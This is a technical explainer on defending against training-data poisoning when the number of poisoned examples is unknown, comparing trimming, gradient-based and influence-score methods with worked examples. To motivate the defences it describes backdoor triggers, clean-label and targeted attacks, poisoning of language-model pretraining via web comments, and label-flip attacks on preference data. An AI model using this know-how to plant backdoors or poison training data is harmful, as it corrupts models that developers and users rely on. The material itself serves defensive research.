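# Trimming poisoned training data when the number of poisoned examples is unknown

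## What is data poisoning, and what does the defender not know?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Some defences delete part of the data and retrain the model on the rest. Most of the difficulty arises because the defender usually doesn't know which examples are poisoned or how many there are.

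A training set is a collection of $n$ examples. Each example is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$: an input, such as the text of an email, and a label, such as "spam". A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and a loss function $\ell(x, y; \theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts $y$ from $x$ with those parameters. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

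Every example counts equally in that average, whoever supplied it. The simplest model predicts the same number for every input, and under squared error the best number is the mean. With 99 honest examples whose value is 10, the model predicts 10. Adding a single example with the value 1,010 raises the prediction to 20. An example that extreme is easy to spot, so a competent attacker uses more poisoned examples with a smaller error in each.

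Attackers also differ in what they can change. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) distinguishes dirty-label poisoning, which corrupts the labels, from clean-label poisoning, which perturbs the inputs and leaves the labels correct. Clean-label attacks suit settings where someone other than the attacker labels the data. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus signatures then supply the label.

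### What attackers want

The oldest aim of data poisoning is to make a model worse at everything. In one early attack that NIST describes, researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words that normally appear in legitimate mail. A filter trained on those emails learns to associate the words with spam and blocks mail that people want. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls this an "indiscriminate attack"; other surveys call it an "untargeted attack" or "availability attack".

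Other attackers want a model that treats one group of people worse than another. For example, if a bank trains a model on past loans, an attacker could add invented applicants from one group who have sound finances but the label "defaulted". The model then gives real applicants from that group lower scores. *What Data Benefits My Classifier?* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses anchoring attacks as test cases, and these work much like this. The attacker picks target examples and places new ones close to them with the opposite label. Overall accuracy need not fall much. The selection method in *Adversarial Bias* (2025) lets an attacker adjust the balance between how much accuracy the model loses and how unfair it becomes.

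A third kind of attacker cares only about how the model classifies a single input, such as a malicious file that a criminal wants to pass as harmless. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested such targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The attacker slightly altered 500 of the pictures without changing their labels. The strongest attack, bullseye polytope, surrounds the target picture with poisoned ones in the model's internal representation. It produced the intended error in 95–100% of trials, though this attacker also knew the pretrained network the victim would build on.

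The last aim is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger. In BadNets, the first such attack, researchers stamped a small patch on some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that class. A road-sign classifier with this flaw could read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread one with the trigger sticker on it.

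Researchers usually measure targeted attacks and backdoors by the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's target inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Han and colleagues measured it for four backdoors that each altered 1% of the training set. Without a defence, the rate was 90–94%. The models still classified about 95% of ordinary test images correctly, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed a problem.

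### Why the size of the attack is unknown

The poisoning budget is the number or fraction of training examples that the attacker controls. If the attacker adds $n_p$ examples to $n$ clean ones, the fraction is $n_p/(n + n_p)$, so adding 100 examples to 900 clean ones makes a budget of 10%. Many defences take this figure as an input, which assumes that the defender knows it. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found that most defences for models that predict a number make this assumption, and called it unrealistic.

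The defender has no obvious way to learn how many training examples are poisoned. Modern training sets come from many unverified sources, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, judge it impractical to inspect every example. Sometimes the attacker does not know the number either. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would reach a language model's training data. They detected comments on 3.4% of crawled web pages, about 72% of planted comments survived the page's conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a crawled page about a 0.13% chance of success. An attacker can try more pages but cannot control which ones get through.

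Past work describes attacks whose poisoned fractions differ by more than a factor of a thousand, so it does little to help a defender with no further information guess the fraction. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which buying expired web domains would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of a large image dataset. At the other end, Cinà and colleagues' survey has a category for attacks that need more than 30% of the training set. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think it plausible that an attacker could poison a large fraction of data that come from sensors, because a few suppliers make most of the devices, the devices share the same weaknesses, and compromising more of them takes almost no extra effort.

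The dataset may also contain no poison. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for datasets of captioned images that automatically chooses how much to remove. It still removed 5–10% of each unpoisoned dataset drawn from a single source and 20% of one drawn from several. Any large dataset contains unusual examples, which a defender expecting an attack can mistake for poison.

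People can miss most poisoned examples when they inspect the data by hand. In a study by Zeng and colleagues, reported by Han and colleagues, 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned examples with altered inputs and correct labels. Attackers have good reason to make poison hard to notice, since a defender who notices it may throw the whole training set away. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that each inconspicuous example does less harm, so the attacker needs more of them. The number of poisoned examples may therefore be large even when they are hard to see.

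### Trimming, and how to measure it

Trimming means deleting selected training examples and retraining the model on the rest, because deleting an example doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The trimming amount, $b$, is the number or fraction of examples the defender deletes. The defender chooses $b$, which may differ from the poisoning budget the attacker chooses. For example, if the attacker poisons 500 examples, the defender might delete 200 or 2,000.

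The defender hopes to improve the retrained model's test performance, meaning its accuracy, fairness or other chosen measure on unseen data. Because those data are not yet available, the defender uses a validation set instead, which is a set of labelled examples that the defender keeps out of training and assumes to be trustworthy.

Poison recall is the share of poisoned examples that a defence deletes, and the clean removal rate is the share of clean examples that it deletes. Across 19 attack set-ups, Li and colleagues' filter averaged a poison recall of 98.4% and a clean removal rate of 5.4%. At those rates, if 1,000 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, the filter would delete 984 poisoned examples and about 5,350 clean ones, so more than four in five deletions would be of clean data. When poison is rare, even a low clean removal rate means that most deleted examples are clean. Researchers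 can compute both rates in an experiment because they planted the poison themselves, but a defender in the field can't compute either one without knowing which examples are poisoned.

For fairness, the measure that recurs in this literature is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' average predicted rates of the favourable outcome. Chhabra and colleagues write it as

$$\left|\, \mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid g = 1] - \mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid g = 0] \,\right|$$

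where $\hat y$ is the model's predicted probability of the favourable outcome and $g$ marks the group. Suppose a lending model gives four applicants from one group approval probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.7. Four applicants from the other group get 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.4. The gap is 0.3, and zero would be parity. If poison drags the second group's average down to 0.2, the gap grows to 0.5. Published results sometimes keep the sign of the difference to show which group the model favours, and then −0.28 is a wider gap than 0.12. A model that refuses everybody has a gap of exactly zero, so the figure means little without the accuracy next to it.

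### What the defender has to work with

Cinà and colleagues list four things that a defender may or may not have: the training data, a separate clean validation set, control over the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters. Trimming requires the data actually used in training, which a company may never see if it pays an outside firm to train its model. Trimming also requires some control over training, at least the ability to order a second run.

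Defences differ most in how much trusted data they need. Li and colleagues' filter needs none. It compares the examples with one another before training starts, using publicly available image and text models. Chhabra and colleagues choose which examples to delete by their estimated effect on a validation set. Han and colleagues' defence needs 22 examples that an expert has checked, 20 clean and two poisoned. They report that earlier defences that rely on verified clean examples assume between 100 and 10,000 of them. The number matters because someone has to check each example, and the annotators' record suggests that a quick look is not enough.

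In Han and colleagues' threat model (the formal list of what each side can do and see), the defender sees only a dataset that mixes clean and poisoned examples. The defender does not know how many examples are poisoned, which ones they are, what the attacker is targeting, or what method the attacker used. Li and colleagues assume much the same and add that the defender cannot tell whether an attack has happened.

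### The problem stated formally

Write $D'$ for the training set as the defender receives it, with any poison included, and $S$ for the subset the defender deletes, so that $S$ contains $b$ examples. Retraining on the remainder gives the parameters

$$\hat\theta_{-S} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{|D' \setminus S|}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D' \setminus S} \ell(x, y; \theta)$$

Let $M$ be the chosen measure of test performance, arranged so that higher is better: accuracy, say, or the demographic parity gap with a minus sign in front. The defender wants

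$$\max_{S \subseteq D'} \; M(\hat\theta_{-S})$$

The subset $S$ may be empty, which covers the case where nobody attacked and every deletion would do harm. The attacker's problem has the same nested structure. In Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' version, the attacker chooses poisoned points to maximise the validation error of the resulting model.

$M$ is measured on unseen data, so the defender has to estimate it, normally by using the same measure on the validation set. There are also far too many subsets to try. A training set of 1,000 examples, tiny by current standards, has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ subsets of size 10. The defender would have to retrain the model for each one, and does not know whether 10 is the right size. Practical methods therefore use a score that is easier to compute as a guide to which examples to delete.

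Deleting too many examples can make the model less accurate. Han and colleagues want cleaning to stop the attack, keep accuracy close to what clean data would have given, and remove few examples, but they note that these requirements conflict. In their tests, FLARE, a defence that looks for unusual activity inside the network, cut the success rate of all four backdoors to about 10% or less, but the models trained on the remaining data classified only 46–55% of ordinary images correctly.

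In the trimming problem, deleting examples is right if the retrained model performs better without them. The best set to delete may therefore include clean examples that harm the model and leave out poisoned examples that don't. This differs from sorting examples into clean and poisoned, where the right answer for each example depends only on whether the attacker touched it.

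## How does trimming work when the defender guesses the budget, and what does a wrong guess cost?

The simplest way to trim is to guess the number of poisoned examples, delete that many of the examples the model fits worst, and retrain. Peter Rousseeuw introduced a similar statistical method, least trimmed squares, in 1984. The statistician decides how many data points to keep, then finds the line and the subset of that size that give the closest fit. In 2018 three research groups applied this and related ideas to corrupted training data. Their methods also require the defender to supply a number, usually a guess at the poisoning budget.

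### Fit, delete and refit

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed TRIM to protect linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a drug dose, from a weighted sum of inputs. The gap between an example's label and the model's prediction is its residual. Suppose the training set $D'$ has $N$ examples and the defender assumes that $b$ of them are poisoned. TRIM then works as follows:

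1. Pick $N-b$ examples at random and fit a model to them.
2. Use that model to compute the residual of every example in $D'$, including the ones left out.
3. Keep the $N-b$ examples with the smallest residuals and fit a new model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

One pass is often not enough, because poison in the first random subset pulls the first model towards itself, which makes its own residuals small. As the kept subset gets cleaner, the model moves back towards the clean data and the remaining poison's residuals grow. An example that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next, since every round ranks the whole training set again.

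The procedure is a way of looking for the solution to this problem:

$$\min_{\theta,\;S}\; \frac{1}{N-b}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D'\setminus S} \ell(x,y;\theta) \qquad \text{with } S\subseteq D' \text{ and } |S|=b$$

Some regression models add a penalty on large weights. The defender wants good test performance, which this formula does not include. TRIM needs no validation set, but it relies on the assumption that the worst-fitting examples are the ones that should be removed.

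The defender also can't use the formula to choose $b$, because deleting the worst-fitting example lowers the average loss on the rest whether or not that example was poisoned. A defender who chose $b$ to minimize that average would delete almost all the data.

### An example with ten numbers

This example again uses the simplest model, which always predicts the mean of its training values. The clean values are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8, with a mean of 2. An attacker adds two values of 10. The defender sees all ten values and deletes the $b$ furthest from the fitted mean.

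| $b$ | Values deleted | Mean of the rest | Distance from the clean mean | Average squared error on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3.6 | 1.6 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.89 | 0.89 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 10, 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 10, 10, 8 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 1.0 |

With $b=1$, one poisoned value remains and keeps the mean too high. With $b=3$, the defender also removes the 8, which is rare but genuine, and the mean drops well below the right answer. In this example, removing one value too many causes about as much error as removing one too few. The defender removes the 8 next because it has the largest residual of the clean values, and ranking by residual doesn't distinguish genuine outliers from poisoned values.

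In practice the defender can't compute the fourth column, because it requires the clean mean. The last column, which the defender can compute, improves all the way down the table and looks best at $b=3$, even though the estimate there is wrong again.

### What TRIM's theorem guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues proved that TRIM always stops, because each round before the last lowers the loss and there are only finitely many subsets. In their experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most.

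They also bounded the damage that poison can do. Let there be $n$ clean examples and $\alpha n$ poisoned ones, with $\alpha<1$, and let the defender set $b=\alpha n$, the true number. Write $\hat\theta$ for the best solution to the trimming problem and $\theta^*$ for the model that training on the clean data alone would give. Then there are $(1-\alpha)n$ clean examples on which the mean squared error of $\hat\theta$ satisfies

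$$\text{MSE}(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right) L(\theta^*)$$

where $L(\theta^*)$ is the loss of the clean model on the clean data. The reasoning is short. TRIM keeps $n$ examples, and at most $\alpha n$ of them can be poisoned, so at least $(1-\alpha)n$ are clean. Keeping exactly the clean examples and using $\theta^*$ was one of the permitted choices, so the best solution can't have a larger total loss than that choice, which is $n\,L(\theta^*)$. Even if all of that loss falls on the clean examples in the kept set, dividing it by $(1-\alpha)n$ gives the bound. With 100 poisoned examples for every 500 clean ones, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the factor is 1.25.

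This holds no matter how the attacker made the poison, but only for the best solution, and TRIM may stop at a worse one. For example, take the ten numbers with $b=4$, and suppose the random first subset is 1, 2, 3, 8, 10 and 10. Its mean is 5.67. The four values furthest from 5.67 are the two 0s and two of the 1s, which are already left out, so TRIM stops there. The estimate is then worse than the 3.6 the defender would have got without trimming.

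The bound also leaves out up to $\alpha n$ clean examples, on which the error can be any size. These may well be the unusual ones, like the 8. The bound assumes, too, that the defender has set $b$ to the true number of poisoned examples.

On real data, TRIM did better than the theorem guarantees. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates and house prices, with poison making up 4–20% of the training data. At 20%, without a defence, their attack changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half the patients under one common type of regression. With TRIM, the test error stayed within 1% of the error of a model trained without poison. On the house prices, one TRIM model had a 6% lower error than the unpoisoned model, presumably because some genuine sales were outliers too. But the researchers told TRIM how many examples were poisoned, so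 these results show how well trimming can work when the guess is right.

### Ranking by loss and by gradient

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) extends the same loop to models other than linear regression. The method ranks examples by their current loss, keeps a fixed fraction with the lowest loss, retrains and repeats. A large neural network can eventually fit every example, including mislabelled ones, and then the loss no longer separates good examples from bad. Shen and Sanghavi noticed that networks fit the clean examples sooner, so they stop the early rounds of training before the network memorises the rest.

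They tested this on backdoors in CIFAR-10, with watermarked images making up 5% of the target class, or about 250 of the 50,000 training images. They deleted 2% of the training set, roughly four times the number of poisoned images. The attack success rate fell from 96–98% to about 1% or less, and accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. So a large overestimate can do little harm when poisoned examples are scarce and clean ones are plentiful. The defence worked poorly without the early stopping.

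High loss is a weak sign of poison, though, when the attacker has planned for it. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, built poisoned examples that push a regression model towards predicting zero for everything while their losses stay in the normal range. Most of the defences they compared, including one that deleted the examples with the highest loss, then did worse than no defence. These defences mostly deleted good data, so poison made up a larger share of what remained. They had been given the true poison fraction, so knowing the budget isn't enough when a defence ranks the examples badly.

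SEVER, their own method, ranks examples by gradient. An example's gradient describes how strongly, and in which direction, it pulls on the model's parameters. A small group of poisoned examples can move the model a long way only if their pulls are strong and point in a similar direction. SEVER fits a model, subtracts the average gradient $\bar g$ from each example's gradient $g_i$, and finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. Each example's score is

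$$\tau_i = \big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$$

SEVER deletes the examples with the highest scores, refits and repeats. On a spam dataset with 1% poison, its error under the worst attack was 7.3%, compared with 13.4–20.5% for the other defences and 3% without poison. At 3% poison, six of the 48 attacks did much more damage, with errors of up to 13.5%. Some poisoned emails had no gradient at first, because the model's predictions matched their labels, and SEVER could detect them only after it had deleted others. A third round of deletion reduced the error to 7.4% or less for all six attacks.

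In theory, a defender can run SEVER without knowing the budget. The full algorithm stops once the gradients are no more spread out than clean ones should be, though the defender then has to know that spread. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that deletes a fixed share of the examples in each round, and they calculated that share from the true poison fraction. For regression, the share was half the poison fraction in each of four rounds, so in total they deleted about twice as many examples as the attacker had added.

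### What happens when the guess is wrong

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, objected that TRIM's original evaluation wasn't applicable in practice because it relied on the true poison fraction. They added 4% poison to the same three datasets by copying realistic inputs and giving them labels at the opposite end of the allowed range. They then ran TRIM with assumed fractions of 0%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, trained several kinds of regression model on the remaining data, and measured their error on separate test data.

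The test error was lowest when the assumed fraction was 4%, and it rose on either side. Below 4%, some poison stayed in the training set and skewed the model. Above 4%, TRIM had no poison left to remove and deleted genuine examples, so the model learned from data that no longer resembled the test data. The same pattern appeared with ten numbers, and here it holds with thousands of examples. Müller and colleagues concluded that "blind overestimation" is a poor strategy and proposed iTrim, which searches for the fraction.

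Shen and Sanghavi took a milder view, describing their method as "not very sensitive" to the guess. They trained a small network on 5% of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after corrupting some labels. The errors were random in some runs and systematic in others, where all the mislabelled images of one digit got the same wrong label. The table gives test accuracy when the share of data they kept was 5, 10 or 15 percentage points below the share that was clean.

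| Clean share and type of error | No defence | 5 points too few | 10 points too few | 15 points too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% clean, systematic | 66.7% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 79.8% |
| 90% clean, systematic | 92.4% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% |
| 30% clean, random | 80.9% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| 90% clean, random | 92.5% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 90.3% |

In the first row, the corruption does so much harm that even a large overestimate of it beats no defense by 13 points. When 90% of the labels are correct, the bad labels do little harm, and removing 10 percentage points too much data lowers accuracy more than they did. The largest loss is in the third row, where keeping 15% of the data when 30% is clean discards at least half of the clean examples and leaves accuracy 13 points below the undefended model. So "not very sensitive" is fair for small mistakes, but sensitivity also depends on how much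 harm the corruption does and how much clean data the defender can spare.

These were simulated labelling mistakes, and the table contains no underestimates of the budget. Müller and colleagues studied deliberate poison in regression, where a single remaining poisoned label at the extreme of the range can have a large effect under squared error. That may be why their results depend more on the guess. Shen and Sanghavi prove that their method approaches the true parameters of a linear model. Their proof requires the defender to err towards deleting too much, by keeping a smaller share of the data than is clean.

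### Trimming flipped preferences

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) applies trimming to the data that teach language models which answers people prefer. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better response. An attacker who flips the label trains the model towards the worse response. The paper's defence against this attack ranks examples by something other than how well the model fits them.

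The analysis uses a simplified model. A fixed function $\psi$ turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and the model's probability of giving a response is proportional to $\exp(\psi\cdot\theta)$. Training changes only $\theta$. For pair $i$, let $v_i$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The gradient of the pair's loss is $\beta(\sigma(z_i)-1)v_i$, where $\beta$ is a constant, $z_i$ measures how strongly the model favours the preferred response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns $z_i$ into a probability. Flipping the label adds $\beta v_i$ to the gradient, making it $\beta\sigma(z_i)v_i$. The added term doesn't depend on $\theta$.

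The defender can therefore work out, before any training, how much a flip of each label would change the gradient. Yang and colleagues call this the pair's impact:

$$s_i=\beta\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

A pair has a high impact if its two responses have very different features. Flipping the label reverses $v_i$ but doesn't change its length, so a flipped pair has the same impact as an unflipped one. Ranking pairs by impact therefore shows where a flip would do the most harm, but not which labels were flipped. Trim-K deletes the $b$ pairs with the highest impact and trains on the rest.

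The defender has to supply $b$ as an upper limit on the number of flips. If it is one, the gradient during training differs from the gradient on the full clean data by at most

$$B + \frac{b\,\delta}{N-b}$$

where $B$ is the error from deleting clean pairs and $\delta$ is the highest impact among the pairs that remain. The second term covers the worst case, in which all $b$ flips are among the pairs the defender kept. If the attacker flips more than $b$ labels, the guarantee no longer applies. If the attacker flips far fewer, the defender has deleted clean pairs for little benefit.

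In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues used 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit and flipped 48,000 of them, or 30%, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each model's choices among 100 candidate responses diverged from those of a model trained on the clean labels. Zero means the two models behave identically. The measure doesn't assess the quality of the responses, so a model could diverge a little and be no worse. The last column of the table covers a softer variant that down-weights high-impact pairs instead of deleting them. Both defences used $b=48{,}000$ throughout.

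| Labels flipped | No defence | Deleting | Down-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 48,000 at random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| The 48,000 with the highest impact | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| 48,000 chosen to reach a target model | 0.289 | 0.335 | 0.320 |

In the first row the budget is wrong, and deleting 30% of a clean dataset gives a divergence of 0.018. Deletion gives the same divergence in the third row, where the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes, because the defender trains on the same 112,000 clean pairs in both cases. The divergence comes from the lost data, and accepting it is worthwhile only if there was an attack.

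Under the targeted attack, deletion made the model worse even though the budget was exactly right. The attacker chose flips whose combined effect would steer the model towards a particular target, and only 42% of them were among the 48,000 pairs with the highest impact. Trim-K therefore deleted about 20,000 flipped pairs and 28,000 clean ones. This reduced the flipped share of the training data from 30% to 25%, but the model ended up further from the clean model, probably because the deleted pairs included many of the clean ones that most strongly counteracted the attack.

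Yang and colleagues also took 6,000 pairs from each of three preference datasets, made a targeted attack on 20% of them, and varied the defender's guess from 0% to 32%. On the Reddit data, the divergence was 0.074 with nothing deleted, 0.088 with 16% deleted and 0.089 with 32% deleted. These figures come from choices between two responses and aren't comparable with the table. The other two datasets also had their highest divergence at 32%. Adding a penalty for moving far from the starting parameters helped much more than trimming did. It cut the divergence on the Reddit data to 0.039 with nothing deleted and 0.036 with 32% deleted.

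They also picked the best amount to delete for each run by comparing the results with the clean model on held-out pairs, which a real defender couldn't do. The best amount was zero in eight of nine runs without the penalty and 32% in eight of nine with it. The attacker had flipped 20% in every run, so the best amount was a poor estimate of the poisoning budget.

### Deleting or down-weighting

The softer variant keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by a weight. If $r$ is the pair's rank by impact, with 1 the highest, the weight is

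$$w = \begin{cases} e^{-(b+1-r)/\tau} & \text{if } r\le b\\ 1 & \text{if } r>b\end{cases}$$

The defender chooses $\tau$. A very small value amounts to deleting the pairs, and a very large one amounts to no defence. Yang and colleagues used $\tau=20{,}000$ in the main experiment. With $b=48{,}000$, the weight is 0.09 for the pair with the highest impact, 0.30 for the pair at rank 24,000, and almost 1 for pairs just inside the limit. The 48,000 pairs keep about 38% of their weight on average, so the defender loses the equivalent of about 30,000 pairs.

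A wrong budget does less damage when the defender down-weights high-impact pairs instead of deleting them. The model still learns something from those pairs, and a slightly larger guess doesn't discard another batch of clean examples. On clean data, down-weighting gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.018 for deletion.

When the guess is right, down-weighting works less well than deletion because flipped pairs also keep part of their weight. Against flips of the highest-impact pairs, down-weighting left a divergence of 0.064, more than three times the divergence under deletion. Deletion also gives a stronger worst-case guarantee, because no pair with an impact above $\delta$ can affect training, whereas down-weighting keeps the most damaging flips in the data at reduced weight.

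In the example with ten numbers, suppose the defender reduces the weight of the worst-fitting values to 0.2 instead of deleting them. With the two 10s present and $b=2$, the weighted mean is 2.38, while deletion gives exactly 2. If there was no attack and the defender wrongly sets $b=1$, deletion removes the 8 and gives 1.14, while down-weighting gives 1.33, which is closer to the clean mean of 2.

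Down-weighting doesn't make up for a poor ranking. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small neural network, for which a pair's impact changes during training and their guarantee doesn't hold. When the defender wrongly assumed that 30% of a clean dataset was poisoned, the divergence was 0.049 with deletion and 0.013 with down-weighting. Under a real targeted attack on 30% of the pairs, it was 0.297 with deletion and 0.241 with down-weighting, both worse than the undefended network's 0.213.

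## How can a defender tell which examples are hurting the model?

Residuals, gradients and label impacts can all be large for harmless examples. A more direct way to rank examples is to estimate how a validation measure, such as loss, would change if the defender deleted one example and retrained the model. This estimate is the example's influence score.

The defender could find the exact answer by retraining the model without each example in turn and measuring the change. With 50,000 training examples, this takes 50,000 training runs. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes how statisticians looking for outliers in linear regression met the same problem and developed faster methods. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts one of these methods, the influence function, to modern machine learning.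 This method needs only one trained model.

### Estimating the effect of one deletion

Like SEVER, the calculation uses gradients, which list how steeply a quantity rises as each parameter increases. It also uses a Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how a gradient changes as the parameters move. The Hessian of the training loss helps determine how far the parameters move when an example is deleted. Deletion moves them only a little in directions where the loss curves steeply, but can move them a long way where the loss is nearly flat.

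Let $\nabla\ell_j$ be the gradient of example $j$'s loss at the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, and let $H$ be the sum of the Hessians of all the training examples' losses. The derivation has four steps:

1. Training ended at a minimum, so the gradients of all the examples add up to zero.
2. Without example $j$, the remaining gradients add up to $-\nabla\ell_j$, so $\hat\theta$ is no longer the minimum.
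3. If the parameters move by a small amount $\Delta$, the sum becomes approximately $-\nabla\ell_j + H\Delta$.
4. At the new minimum the sum is zero again, so $\Delta \approx H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j$.

Step 3 uses the Hessian of the whole training set, including the deleted example. This makes little difference as long as no single example contributes much of the Hessian.

The defender then needs to know how this movement affects the validation measure, $f$. Multiplying the movement by the gradient of $f$ gives the influence score:

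$$I_j = \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_j$$

A negative score means that deleting the example should lower $f$. Lower is better for validation loss and the demographic parity gap, so examples with negative scores are the candidates for deletion. Koh and Liang define their score as the effect of giving an example slightly more weight, so its sign is reversed.

The formula assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single minimum, and that training reached it. Logistic regression, a standard model for sorting inputs into two classes, meets these conditions if it includes a penalty on large weights.

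Computing and inverting $H$ takes on the order of $Np^2+p^3$ operations for $N$ examples and $p$ parameters, which is far too many for a large network. Koh and Liang avoid most of this computation by calculating $H^{-1}\nabla f$ once, without writing out $H$, and then taking its dot product with each example's gradient.

### Scores for loss and for fairness

Chhabra and colleagues compute separate scores for different goals. For accuracy, they let $f$ be the total loss on the validation set $V$:

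$$I_j^{\text{loss}} = \sum_{(x,y)\in V}\nabla\ell(x,y;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_j$$

For fairness, $f$ is the demographic parity gap on the validation set, written $f_{\text{gap}}$:

$$I_j^{\text{gap}} = \nabla f_{\text{gap}}(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_j$$

In logistic regression, the gradient of a predicted probability $\hat y$ is $\hat y(1-\hat y)x$. If group 1 has the higher average prediction, the gradient of the gap is the average of $\hat y(1-\hat y)x$ over group 1 minus its average over group 0. People with probabilities near 0.5 contribute most to this gradient, because a small change in the model changes their probabilities most. The calculation needs each validation example's group but not its label.

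The two formulas differ only in $\nabla f$, but they can give the same example scores with opposite signs. Chhabra and colleagues generated a toy dataset in which one group made up much of the positive class and the other much of the negative class. Most of the 150 training points had positive scores for loss, so deleting them would make the model less accurate, but most had negative scores for the parity gap.

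### The trimming algorithm

Chhabra and colleagues turn the scores into a trimming algorithm that needs only one round of scoring:

1. Train a model on the data as received and compute every training example's influence score.
2. Count the negative scores, and call this number $b'$.
3. Sort the examples from the most negative score to the most positive.
4. Delete the first $\min(b, b')$ examples and retrain on the rest.

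The cap $b$ is the most examples the defender is willing to delete, so the defender can set it without estimating the poisoning budget. If $b$ is 600 and only 250 examples have negative scores, the defender deletes those 250. If 9,000 do, the defender deletes the 600 with the most negative scores.

$b'$ also does not estimate the poisoning budget. Because the training gradients cancel at the minimum, the influence scores add up to zero, apart from a correction for any penalty on large weights. So unless every score is zero, some are negative even without an attack. On the toy dataset, deleting every point with a negative fairness score would have removed most of the training data, but the cap of 10 prevented this.

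Genuine examples can also have strongly negative scores. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children under ten from a training set of diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model misclassified many of the children in the test set. For one of those errors, the four training children had scores 30–40 times as large in magnitude as the next largest, and the scores of the three who had returned were strongly negative. Their records were correct, and the model made the error because the other 20 children were missing.

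Chhabra and colleagues also tried the algorithm on four unpoisoned real datasets, deleting up to 5% of the training data. Fairness improved, as did accuracy on inputs altered to fool the model, while random deletion improved neither. Ordinary accuracy barely changed on three of the datasets but rose by 10% on the fourth, a set of bank marketing records. The researchers suspect the models trained on the other three were already about as accurate as they could be.

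### An example with five values

Suppose the training values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the model predicts their mean, which is 2. The single validation value is 0. If the loss is half the squared error, the validation loss is 2 and its gradient is 2. Each training example contributes 1 to the Hessian, so $H=5$.

| Training value | Gradient | Influence score | True change in validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
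| Each 0 | +2 | +0.8 | +1.125 |
| 10 | −8 | −3.2 | −2 |

The score for the 10 is $2\times\tfrac15\times(-8)=-3.2$. It is the only negative score, so $b'=1$ and the algorithm deletes only the 10, even if the defender sets $b$ to 3. With $b=3$, TRIM would also delete two of the zeros.

The scores have the right signs but the wrong sizes. A fall of 3.2 is impossible, since the loss is only 2 to begin with. The formula makes two errors. It predicts that deleting the 10 will lower the mean by 1.6, but the mean falls by 2 because it is now averaged over one fewer value. The formula also assumes that the validation loss keeps its current slope, although the loss flattens out as the mean approaches 0. For the 10, this second error is larger, so the score exaggerates the benefit of deletion. For the zeros, both errors make the score too small.

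### Groups of examples

The algorithm scores each example by its individual effect and ranks them, but it deletes many at once. This works best if the effect of deleting a group is close to the sum of its members' scores.

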